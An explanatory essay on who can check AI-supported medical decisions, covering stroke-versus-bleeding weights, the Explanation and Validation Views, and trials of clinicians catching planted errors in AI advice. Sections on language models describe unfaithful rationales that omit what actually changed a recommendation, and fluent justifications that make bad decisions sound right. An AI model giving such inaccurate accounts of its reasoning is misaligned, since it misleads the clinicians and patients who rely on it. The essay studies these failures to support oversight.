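# Who should be able to check AI-supported medical decisions

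## What is there to check in an AI-supported medical decision?

An AI-supported medical decision is a decision about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or insurance cover that someone makes with the help of an artificial intelligence system. The system may mark a suspicious area on an X-ray, estimate a patient's chance of a stroke, suggest a drug or summarise a long medical record. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that insurers have begun to use AI to automate decisions on whether to authorise care, and that patients and clinicians have sued over refusals they regard as opaque and unjust.

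In clinical care, a person normally makes the final decision. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which an algorithm produces a recommendation from the patient's electronic data and the clinician either accepts it or substitutes their own decision. But the clinician's control over the decision has little value if they cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Telling them apart requires verification, which means checking an AI output, the evidence for it, or the reasons for acting on it by some means other than the output itself.

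Suppose a woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. A tool predicts her risk and recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily, which prevents strokes but increases bleeding. Her doctor can check the output, which means checking whether her risk of stroke is as high as the tool predicts. The doctor can also check the evidence, which means checking whether sound studies support the prediction and the drug, and whether those studies included patients like her. The third thing to check is the justifying reasons, which means checking whether it follows, if every number is right, that she should take the drug.

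A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates "normative" reasons, which favour an action, from "motivating" reasons, for which someone in fact acts. With software, people also use the word for the causes of an output. If the model's formula gives a lot of weight to age, then the woman's age explains why her score came out high. That a stroke could leave her unable to live alone is a reason to treat her. A doctor could know everything about the formula and still have no view on that. (Whether clinicians need to know the causes at all before they act is a long-running dispute.)

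### An invented example

The figures here are invented. Among 100 patients like this woman, the tool predicts the following over a year:

| | Without the drug | With the drug | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strokes | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 fewer |
| Major bleeds | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 more |

Strokes and bleeds are different harms, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. The sum needs a weight. Let a major bleed count w times as much as a stroke. Treating 100 patients for a year then brings a net gain, in units of one stroke, of

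2.4 − 1.6w

which is above zero only when w is below 2.4 / 1.6 = 1.5. At w = 0.25 the drug is worth two whole strokes per 100 patients a year. At w = 2 it does net harm, equal to 0.8 of a stroke. Cardiologists do real versions of this sum under the name "net clinical benefit"; a recent example is *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, on a procedure that seals off a pouch of the heart where clots tend to form. The invented rates are realistic enough. Cohort studies of patients on anticoagulants find 1.5 to 2.5 strokes and 2 to 4 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, as Rusin, Konieczyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk*.

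Checking the 2.4 and the 1.6 is an epistemic task, and one doctor's experience is not enough for it. Suppose a doctor follows 50 untreated patients for a year. If the tool is right about the 4.0, the doctor should expect two strokes but has a 13% chance of seeing none. If the true rate is half as high, that chance is 36%, so a year without strokes is consistent with either rate. The 2.4 is even harder to check, because no patient spends the same year both on and off the drug. That requires comparing large groups of patients, preferably in a randomised trial.

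The trial's patients may also differ from this woman. *Common Cancer Types and Risk of Stroke and Bleeding*, a study of patients in England, found a higher risk of bleeding in people with cancer and a similar risk of stroke, and it raises the possibility that anticoagulants harm some of them. If the woman has cancer and the drug adds 3.2 bleeds per 100 patients instead of 1.6, the break-even weight drops from 1.5 to 0.75. An error in the tool's output can have the same effect. If her real stroke risk is 2.0 per 100 and the drug still prevents 60% of strokes, it prevents 1.2 per 100, and the break-even weight is again 0.75. The tool may also lack an important input. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* argues that the benefit depends partly on how much of the time the heart spends in fibrillation, which a "yes" in the diagnosis field does not record.

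No trial of the drug can determine w. Checking it is a normative task, although researchers can ask patients what their own w is. Rusin and colleagues did so with 167 patients at a Polish clinic. A physician explained what a stroke and a major bleed involve, then showed each patient a card numbered 0 to 12 and asked how many major bleeds they would accept to prevent one major stroke. The physician then asked whether they could tolerate one more, or one fewer. The median answer was 4, and the middle half ran from 2 to 5. Someone who accepts four bleeds to avoid one stroke treats a bleed as about a quarter as bad as a stroke, so w is roughly 0.25 for the median patient and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the middle half. In *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, 152 patients rated a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside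 the skull, which puts w near 0.4. The study's 164 physicians had different preferences from the patients.

On those figures, most patients would want the drug in the invented example, with or without the cancer, but a few would not. A patient who would not accept even one bleed to prevent a stroke has a w above 1, possibly above 1.5. Rusin and colleagues report that such patients were more common in an earlier Canadian study than in theirs. Everyone they recruited had been taking an anticoagulant for at least a month, which probably excluded the people who fear bleeding most.

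### The weight inside the tool

A tool's recommendation depends on a value of w even if the tool doesn't show it, and a checker can sometimes work it out. Suppose the tool recommends the drug to everyone whose yearly stroke risk is above 2 in 100. For 100 patients exactly at that cut-off, the drug prevents 1.2 strokes and adds 1.6 bleeds, so the cut-off is right only if a bleed is 0.75 times as bad as a stroke (w = 0.75). The tool would also recommend the drug to a patient whose risk is 2.5 in 100 and who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke. For every 100 patients like her, the drug prevents 1.5 strokes and causes 1.6 bleeds, which by her own values is slightly more harm than good. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) argues that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic for this kind of reason, since patients differ in how they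 regard false positives and false negatives.

Fixed weights were common in medicine before anyone put them into AI. Most analyses of anticoagulants count a bleed inside the skull as 1.5 times as bad as a stroke from a clot, according to *Reducing age bias in decision analyses of anticoagulation* (Pappas, Vijan and colleagues, 2018). (This weight matches the break-even point in the invented example only by coincidence, and it covers only bleeds inside the skull, which are among the worst.) The researchers simulated about three million patients and compared the quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, lost to each event. A QALY is a year of life adjusted down for poor health. The average ratio was 1.60, close to the usual 1.5, but on one set of assumptions it fell from 3.41 at age 40 to 1.09 at age 90. The single weight therefore made the drug look too good for the young and not good enough for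 the old. With a weight that fits their age, 50-year-olds at low risk of stroke move from net benefit to net harm, while the expected benefit for 90-year-olds at the same risk score goes up.

Some recommendations have no cut-off to reason back from. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine a woman with advanced cancer who wants to live until her granddaughter's birth. An opaque algorithm, built to maximise QALYs, recommends palliative care. Validation can show that its recommendations usually maximise QALYs, but not whether this one rests on an expectation of severe pain, which might change her mind, or on something she cares less about. One proposed remedy, reported in *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, is to run tools through a library of value-laden test cases and publish the results on a label. A hospital could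 then see whether a tool's choices are closer to those of most insurers or of most patients. That would help the hospital choose a tool, but an individual patient may not agree with the majority.

### Competence, authority and responsibility

Epistemic competence is the ability to judge whether a claim is true or well supported. It includes the knowledge, data access and time needed to do so, so an excellent cardiologist who has four minutes and no access to the validation study lacks it for this purpose. Normative competence is the ability and recognised standing to judge whether an action is right, given the values, risks and rights at stake. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) links the first to the question "What is true?" and the second to "What ought to be done?" It describes a hypothetical child with a heart defect and a tool that reliably predicts a high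 risk of side effects from one of the child's medicines. If an equally effective drug is available, the doctor can switch. If the child's heart depends on the current drug and the alternatives are dangerous, it may be wiser to continue and monitor more closely, even though the prediction is the same.

The two competences overlap. The ratio that Pappas and colleagues calculated depends on how many patients die or stay disabled after each event, an estimate that better data can correct. It also depends on a discount rate they had to assume, which sets how much less a future year of life counts than a present one. For a 60-year-old, the ratio is 1.83 at a rate of 2% and 2.29 at 6%. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* goes further and argues that evaluating an AI system's performance requires someone to state values. That seems right, since any score for a diagnostic tool depends on how bad a missed case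 is considered compared with a false alarm. The distinction is still useful because it helps a checker decide whether to seek more data or talk with the patient.

In Muralidharan and colleagues' division of the work, the physician checks that a decision fits the medical evidence, and the patient checks that it fits her values. This is roughly right, but *Doctor Knows Best* (Popowicz, 2021) points out that patients also have evidence, because only they have direct access to how their symptoms feel. Doctors can also help patients reason about their values, for instance by telling them when a fear rests on a medical mistake.

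Competence does not guarantee epistemic authority, which is the status of a source whose judgement others have good reason to accept in place of their own. On Popowicz's account, a source needs skill and access to evidence, and the other person must recognise that skill. A hospital statistician who has found that the tool overstates stroke risk may still lack this authority with the doctors who use it. Doctors have it with their patients, within limits. Popowicz adopts a distinction between which therapy is best, all things considered, and what this doctor and this patient ought to do. A doctor can guide a patient's thinking about whether to accept a harsh treatment to have more time with her family, but cannot settle the question for her by giving a verdict.

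Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome, and people can have it without being able to check anything. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends when to start insulin and may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. A clinician who knows nothing about the training data has no way of noticing this, but may still be legally accountable. Lawton and colleagues therefore compare the clinician to a heat sink that absorbs liability. Some doctors expect to be held responsible in this way. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know" about a hypothetical suicide after a doctor had trusted the machine.

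One reply is that doctors have always relied on tests they could not rebuild. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, call this the ordinary evidence model, in which an AI output is one more piece of medical evidence and a doctor who uses it with normal professional judgement has done enough. They reject the model, partly because doctors have no control over how developers build the system, and partly because a doctor who cannot see its uncertainties and biases cannot properly explain the decision to patients. The reply has some merit, since few doctors could rebuild a blood test. But they can rely on the test because a laboratory and a regulator have checked it, so the model works only where someone else has done the equivalent for the AI system. Tambone and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about responsibility, which they think several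 parties can share without its disappearing.

### Who the checkers are

In Harvard Magazine, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School asks who works with an AI system's output, who tests it and who oversees the automation. The people who might fill these roles normally see quite different things.

- Clinicians see the patient, the record and the output, but rarely the training data.
- Patients know their symptoms and what they want from treatment; they often do not see the output, and may not know that a tool was involved.
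- Developers have the code, the training data and the test results, and they chose what the system optimises. They never meet the patient.
- Hospitals and other deployers, meaning the organisations that put a system to use, hold the records of their own patients and can compare predictions with what happened, if they have staff who know how.
- Insurers see claims, the records that come with them and their own rules for cover.
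- Auditors from outside see whatever the developer or the hospital lets them see.
- Regulators see the file that a developer submits and, later, reports of harm. They do not see individual decisions.

None of them has both the 2.4 and the patient's own w in view from the start.

### Predictive models and language models

What can be checked also depends on the kind of model. A predictive model takes a set of inputs and returns a number or a category. If it predicts the risk of a stroke within a year, anyone with enough records can take 1,000 untreated patients with a predicted risk of 4%, wait a year and count whether about 40 of them had a stroke. This check works equally well for a neural network and for a simpler model such as a linear regression. A person can write out the linear regression as a formula and recompute its output, but Muralidharan and colleagues argue that nobody can work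 out why a neural network produced a given output from a given input.

A language model produces text, which gives a checker much less to count. A one-page summary of a patient's record may contain thirty separate claims, and a checker has to trace each one to the record, then look for what the summary left out. Any of the claims may be a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the sources. Rewording a question can change the answer, so good results on one set of test questions are a weaker guide to the next question than a year of stroke counts is to the next patient. The model can also give an argument for its recommendation, which a doctor can assess as they would a colleague's. But the weights are harder to find in prose. "The benefits outweigh the bleeding risk" is a claim about the 2.4, the 1.6 and w together, but it gives no figure for any of them.

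## Must those who rely on medical AI be able to follow its reasons?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what a doctor needs before acting on the output of an opaque AI tool, such as a stroke risk of 4%. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines the two main positions. On the Explanation View, the doctor is justified in using the output only with access to an explanation of why the tool produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the tool has passed the kind of tests for safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

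A supporter of the Explanation View can also demand validation, since the view states only a necessary condition. The Validation View states a sufficient condition, so it implies nothing about untested systems. The views conflict only over systems that have passed their tests but that nobody can explain. These can include deep neural networks, which are among the most accurate models in medicine.

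### The case for validation

The Validation View rests on a comparison with drugs. Doctors are justified in prescribing a drug that has done well in good trials, even if nobody knows how it works. An AI system that has done well in equally good tests is similar in every way that matters. So doctors are justified in using its output too, whether or not anyone can explain it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compared black-box medical AI to aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed for many years without understanding how they worked. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds general anaesthesia and the common antidepressants. According to Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, London also points out that the causal theories behind some treatments turned out to be wrong, so a doctor who insists on a theory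 may end up with worse evidence. London warns that if medicine puts explanation above testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed".

The claim about drugs is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that AI systems are similar in the relevant ways. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, note that many AI systems offer a diagnosis, which makes them more like a second opinion than a tool. The systems also rely on relationships in the data that no doctor would think of, and they cannot distinguish relevant patterns from accidental ones.

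Both camps cite the same case. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors distrusted the prediction because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. London replied that it was correct because patients with asthma got faster and more intensive care, so more of them survived. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 6% of those with asthma, who go straight to intensive care. Without that care, 20% of the patients with asthma would die. A test against hospital records would confirm the 6%. But if the hospital used the predicted risk to decide who could go home, it would send the asthma patients home first, and their death rate would rise towards 20%.

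This is an objection to testing a tool only against old records, and it does not have to defeat the Validation View. A trial that counted deaths among patients whose doctors used the score could have exposed the problem, and Holm reports that supporters of validation do want evidence that tools improve outcomes. Theunissen and Browning doubt that an explanation of the output would have done better, since it would have listed asthma as the most predictive factor. That seems a little harsh, because a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the score at least has a reason to investigate. But the doctor needs to know about the intensive care, and the explanation would not include it.

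### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the Validation View with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. On this theory, people are justified in believing an AI system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In its formal version, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system whose earlier results were right by chance.

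Their example is a tool that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Say one such tool is right 95% of the time and a worse one 50% of the time. The worse tool has a one in eight chance of getting its first three doses right, and if it does, its record looks exactly like that of a good tool. Yet its fourth dose is still only 50% likely to be right. The hospital therefore needs grounds for thinking that its own tool is the reliable kind. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations:

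- **Verification and validation methods.** Verification has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in medicine and ethics: developers compare the system's solutions with solutions they already know. Validation compares its results with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers work out whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a bad simplification.
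- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This covers how earlier designs and uses of such systems turned out.
- **Expert knowledge.** People who know the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability differs between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

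A hospital can use all four indicators without following the system's internal steps. Durán and Jongsma think that trying to follow those steps is a mistake. Engineers typically try to make an opaque algorithm transparent by building a second algorithm that shows how the first one works, perhaps as a heat map or a decision tree. But the user then needs a reason to believe that the display is accurate, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque as the first.

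Durán and Jongsma's argument is a good one against blind faith in displays, but it doesn't go as far as they suggest. A checker can measure how often the explaining algorithm's predictions agree with the original's across thousands of cases. And some models need no second algorithm, because they are simple enough for a person to read directly. Durán and Jongsma reply that restricting medicine to such models might defeat the purpose of having AI, but whether simple models are less accurate is disputed. Their position on transparency also shifts between the abstract, which presents computational reliabilism as not requiring transparency, and the main text, which proposes transparency as a further indicator and calls it "necessary, although not sufficient". If they do hold that transparency is necessary, they are much closer to the Explanation View than their title suggests.

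Durán and Jongsma conclude that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its result, and that this justified belief is necessary for acting on the result but does not by itself justify the act. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction, and both are putting safety first. If the risk is 30% (an invented figure), treating ten such babies early means giving about seven of them antibiotics for an infection they would never get, while waiting means that about three start an infection untreated.

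### The case for explanation

Holm starts from evidence-based medicine, in which doctors combine the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. For many decisions this involves shared decision-making, where doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. He borrows a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor cannot tell her why this is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm argues that the doctor therefore can't share the decision with her properly, however accurate the system is. He limits the claim to decisions of this kind and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for others.

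The woman might be asking why removing both breasts is better for her than removing one, or why the system ranked it first. To answer the first question, she needs to know her chances of recurrence and survival under each option, which an account of how the model weighted its inputs would not give her. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors must be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm. This works if the doctor has other evidence about the treatments. If the system's ranking is the only evidence that one operation is better than another, the doctor can pass on only the ranking, and Holm's argument is much stronger.

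Explanations also have to be good enough to serve their purpose. Most methods are post hoc, meaning they examine a finished model from outside. Funer describes one called LIME. For the stroke tool, it would alter the patient's record many times, for example by slightly lowering the age or blood pressure, and measure how the predicted risk changes. It would then fit a simple formula to those changes. The formula might show that, for patients similar to this one, age affects the prediction more than anything else. For an X-ray, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output.

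Critics object that a heat map shows where the important area is but not what in that area mattered. A doctor will tend to assume it was whatever they would have noticed themselves. Holm replies that developers can add text that names the relevant features. Critics also object that a post hoc explanation is only a rationale, which may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent the original model. Holm answers that many scientific explanations simplify. The ideal gas law is false of every real gas, yet it helps people understand how gases behave.

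The comparison with the gas law is partly fair, but physicists know from tests on real gases when the law breaks down, for example at high pressure. A doctor looking at a heat map usually doesn't know when it is unreliable. Holm accepts that the challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standard of validated scientific models. But then an explanation needs validation before anyone can rely on it, so a supporter of the Explanation View needs the other side's methods.

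### When accuracy is not enough

Funer thinks that how much insight a doctor needs into an AI's output depends on the decision. Statistics simplify, and a patient always differs from the statistical picture in some respects, which he calls an "epistemic gap". To close it, a doctor has to fit the output into everything else they know about the patient, which is difficult if they can't see what the output was based on. He accepts that accuracy may be enough for image-based diagnosis, such as detecting skin cancer, and for low-risk treatments that a doctor can reverse, but not for judging whether a patient is capable of consenting or whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. Between these extremes, the need for insight grows with the reach of the decision, its risks and how hard it is to undo. He makes an exception for emergencies and cases with no alternative.

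This is sensible as a rule of thumb, but London's example of lithium fits it badly. Funer treats giving a drug as a limited decision whose effects doctors can largely make up for afterwards. Yet patients take lithium for years, and slightly too much of it is toxic. Doctors still prescribe it without fully understanding how it works, because they have evidence from trials and can monitor the level in the blood. So not every serious decision requires an explanation. Funer's view is more convincing for life support, where no amount of data can settle whether continuing is right for this person. An explanation of the output would not settle that either, but it could reveal that something the patient cares about had played no part in the recommendation.

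His example of skin cancer is also less neutral than he suggests. A tool that labels moles as suspicious has a value judgement built into its cut-off, just as the stroke tool does. A doctor needs to know where the cut-off is and who chose it, even if nobody can explain how the network reads the image.

### Positions in between

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews 44 peer-reviewed papers from 2016 to 2024 that took a position on whether AI decision support in healthcare must be explainable. Seventeen papers treat explainability as a default requirement, 17 oppose a general requirement, and 10 make it depend on context, for example on the risk or on whether there is an alternative. This split shows that hospitals and legislators have no consensus to follow, though a count of philosophy papers can't settle who is right,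 and the review left out surveys of doctors and patients.

The split is not simply about the facts. Several authors in the review agree that post hoc explanations create false confidence. Some of them conclude that medicine should stop asking for explanations, while others conclude that it should use only models that people can read directly. Some of the disagreement may also be verbal. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, treat explainability as something that depends on the context, the audience and the purpose, so an engineer and a surgeon may be asking for different things under the same name. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* makes a practical argument, that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. (A more accurate tool does no good if doctors ignore it.)

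*Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) defends transparency as a benefit to weigh against others, such as accuracy, but not as a requirement. Its example is a doctor who plans one treatment and then sees that a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this, learns of a genetic disposition they had overlooked, and changes the plan for a reason they understand. If the model were opaque, the doctor would have to either overrule a system that is usually right or abandon their own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

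Two of the three had earlier helped write the strongest objection to this, with Muralidharan. A patient called Hal learns that an algorithm recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because he likes badminton. This might be a sign of something relevant to his prospects or a quirk of the training data, and Hal has no way of telling. Lim and colleagues answer that developers should design better explanations and that doctors need training in how to use them. They also give a case in which an odd factor proved useful. A model linked creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, to the outcome of a treatment for cardiac arrest, and researchers went on to develop a new score that included it. The example is a good one for research. It is weaker support for explanations at the bedside, where a doctor has minutes to decide whether a strange factor is a discovery or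 a mistake. (Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians avoid errors have had mixed results.)

Theunissen and Browning want a different kind of explanation, which they call institutional. They argue that a doctor mainly needs reasons to rely on the system, and that these are largely facts about the people who built it and put it to use. An institutional explanation covers what the designers wanted the system to do, which patients' data they trained it on, what values they built into it, how it performs in real clinics and how often someone will audit it.

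Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, was about 90% accurate in the lab, where the images were sharp, centred and well lit. In real clinics, many images were blurred or dark, and the system often could not read them, which made extra work for the nurses. A description of the images the developers had used might have helped people foresee this problem, but a heat map would not have.

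An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict which patients would deteriorate. Nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was defensible at the time because the alternatives were hardly better. But they think that eight months later, after the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, hospitals could no longer justify using it without a test.

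The institution owes these reasons to the doctor, who has to be able to pass them on. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because a model predicted that it would make a recurrence less likely. They could not tell her how the model had been trained, which cancers it worked best for or when it had last been evaluated. This is only one anecdote, but the answers could have helped her, and none would have required explaining the model's internal workings.

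The obvious weakness is that developers and hospitals would be vouching for themselves. Theunissen and Browning cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observes that a consent form reassures patients only because they already trust medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight. AI developers would need similar safeguards behind their explanations, because without them an institutional explanation is little more than well-informed advertising.

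### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model will produce reasons in plain English whenever a doctor asks, but these may not be what supporters of the Explanation View want, because the reasons are generated text too. A rationale is faithful if it reports the considerations that actually led to the answer, and a fluent rationale may not be faithful. A rationale written after the answer cannot have caused it. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, because the model produces each new piece of text from the text before it, but other parts of the prompt can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

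A checker can test for this from outside the model. In the earlier example of the woman with atrial fibrillation, the checker could give the model two copies of her record, identical except that one contains a note that a senior colleague dislikes anticoagulants. The checker would run each copy many times to rule out chance. If the model usually recommends the drug without the note and usually advises against it with the note, but its rationale only ever mentions her risk of bleeding, then the rationale has left out something that changed the recommendation. The test catches only the influences that someone thinks to vary. A model could pass it for notes from colleagues and still give different advice depending on the patient's postcode.

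Unfaithful rationales are a problem for Holm's proposal to add text to heat maps, because the text would have to be tested separately. They matter less to people who want a justification for a recommendation and don't care what caused it. Muralidharan and colleagues imagined a "justifiable AI", a language model that gives plausible justifications for another system's recommendations, whether or not they match how that system works. A doctor can check the facts in such a justification against the record, as they can with a summary.

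Lim and colleagues have some sympathy with this idea but compare the language model to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend every decision. A good enough rhetorician can make a bad decision sound right, and tired or frightened people are poor at spotting subtle flaws in an argument. They cite tests in which GPT-4 made logical errors. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, which makes them more useful, but the worry remains because a model that argues better is also harder to catch when it is wrong. Lim and colleagues add that even a sound justification is no evidence that the same reasoning would give accurate predictions for new patients.

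The Validation View has its own difficulties with language models. A drug trial tests one substance for a particular condition, whereas doctors can ask a language model almost anything. Developers have known solutions for exam questions but fewer for the questions doctors ask at work. Robustness is a bigger concern than with a stroke score because the answers are so sensitive to wording. If the developer keeps replacing the model, the old version's history of use is also weak evidence about the new one. A hospital can make the comparison with drugs closer by restricting the model to one task, such as summarising discharge letters, and testing it on that. If the hospital wants to rely on the model's rationales, it should also test how often they are faithful.

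### Who needs which competence

On the Validation View, the people who design and judge the tests need most of the competence. A doctor needs to know what outcome the tests measured and whether they included patients like the one being treated. Durán and Jongsma want clinicians to learn the limitations of the models they rely on, but do not expect them to understand the algorithm fully. The Explanation View requires much more of the doctor, who needs enough statistics to interpret a list of weighted factors, enough medical knowledge to see whether the factors make sense, and the time to do both. With institutional explanations, the hospital also needs someone who can question the developer and explain the answers in terms clinicians can use.

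On either view, doctors and patients must still make the value judgments themselves, since neither accuracy nor an explanation of the output can supply what Holm calls the evaluative premises of a decision. Funer (2022) adds in *The Deception of Certainty* that expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but that the advice is legitimate only if the patient can question the reasoning behind it.

A doctor can often meet that condition without seeing inside the tool. In the atrial fibrillation case, the doctor can explain to the patient that the tool's predictions held up in patients like her, that trials found the drug prevents most strokes, and that she has said she fears a stroke far more than a bleed. The patient can challenge any of these. If the doctor has only an opaque ranking of treatments, the patient has nothing to challenge, and the doctor should look for other evidence before recommending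 the top-ranked treatment.

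## How well do clinicians catch wrong AI advice?

A doctor who checks an AI system's advice can fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. Most experiments concentrate on the first error. Researchers give doctors vignettes, which are short written cases with a known answer, along with AI advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and score the doctors' diagnoses. If the doctors do worse with the wrong advice, researchers usually call this automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because an automated system made it. It is hard to show, however, that doctors over-relied on the advice because it came from an automated system.

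### Planted errors

In Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of this question. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which NEJM AI published in April 2026. All 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ordinary reference sources and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got this advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next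 steps.

In the preprint, physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of about 14 points after statistical adjustment. Physicians given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's review of recent research, gives the published trial's accuracy as 90% and 76%.

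These averages understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because the group given flawed advice still received sound advice on half its cases. If these physicians did as well as the other group on those cases, their accuracy on the other three must have fallen by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, accuracy fell by about 41 points among those who read a wrong suggestion. This estimate is rough because it assumes all the cases were equally hard, but it suggests that about four in ten of them gave up a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right.

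Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have replied that this may be the ordinary effect of wrong information and not automation bias. A doctor who got the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague might have done just as badly. Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out because they had no third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name. The patient is misdiagnosed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If doctors trust machines too much, teaching them about machines may help. If any plausible diagnosis sways whoever reads it, hospitals would do better to change when doctors see the advice, or to reduce how much wrong advice reaches them.

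The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect participants from wrong AI advice. Because all of them had the training, the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that it made no difference.

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The detection rate was no better when more was at stake for the patient. This result looks much worse than the one from Pakistan, but the tasks are different. A doctor can miss a false sentence and still make the right diagnosis, either because the sentence doesn't matter or because other evidence outweighs it.

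A detection rate also needs to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, since a clinician who marked every sentence as suspect would find every hallucination. The detection rate depends, too, on who decides what counts as a hallucination. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, cites work in which evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of hallucination and how risky it was. The 15.8% figure is still poor despite these caveats, but it is not a general measure of how much doctors miss.

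### Would the doctors have been wrong anyway?

Doctors sometimes agree with wrong AI advice without being influenced by it, because a hard case can mislead the doctor and the AI system in the same way. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 voice consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. In a random selection of the consultations, the doctor could see suggestions from a diagnostic assistant, also built on OpenAI's models. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor could not see them.

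The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion. The first row follows by subtraction from the paper's totals.

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Assistant was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 17 points |

Doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong suggestions 57% of the time when they could see them, and made the same mistakes about 40% of the time when the suggestions were hidden. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 57%, because it excludes mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. Even that difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points.

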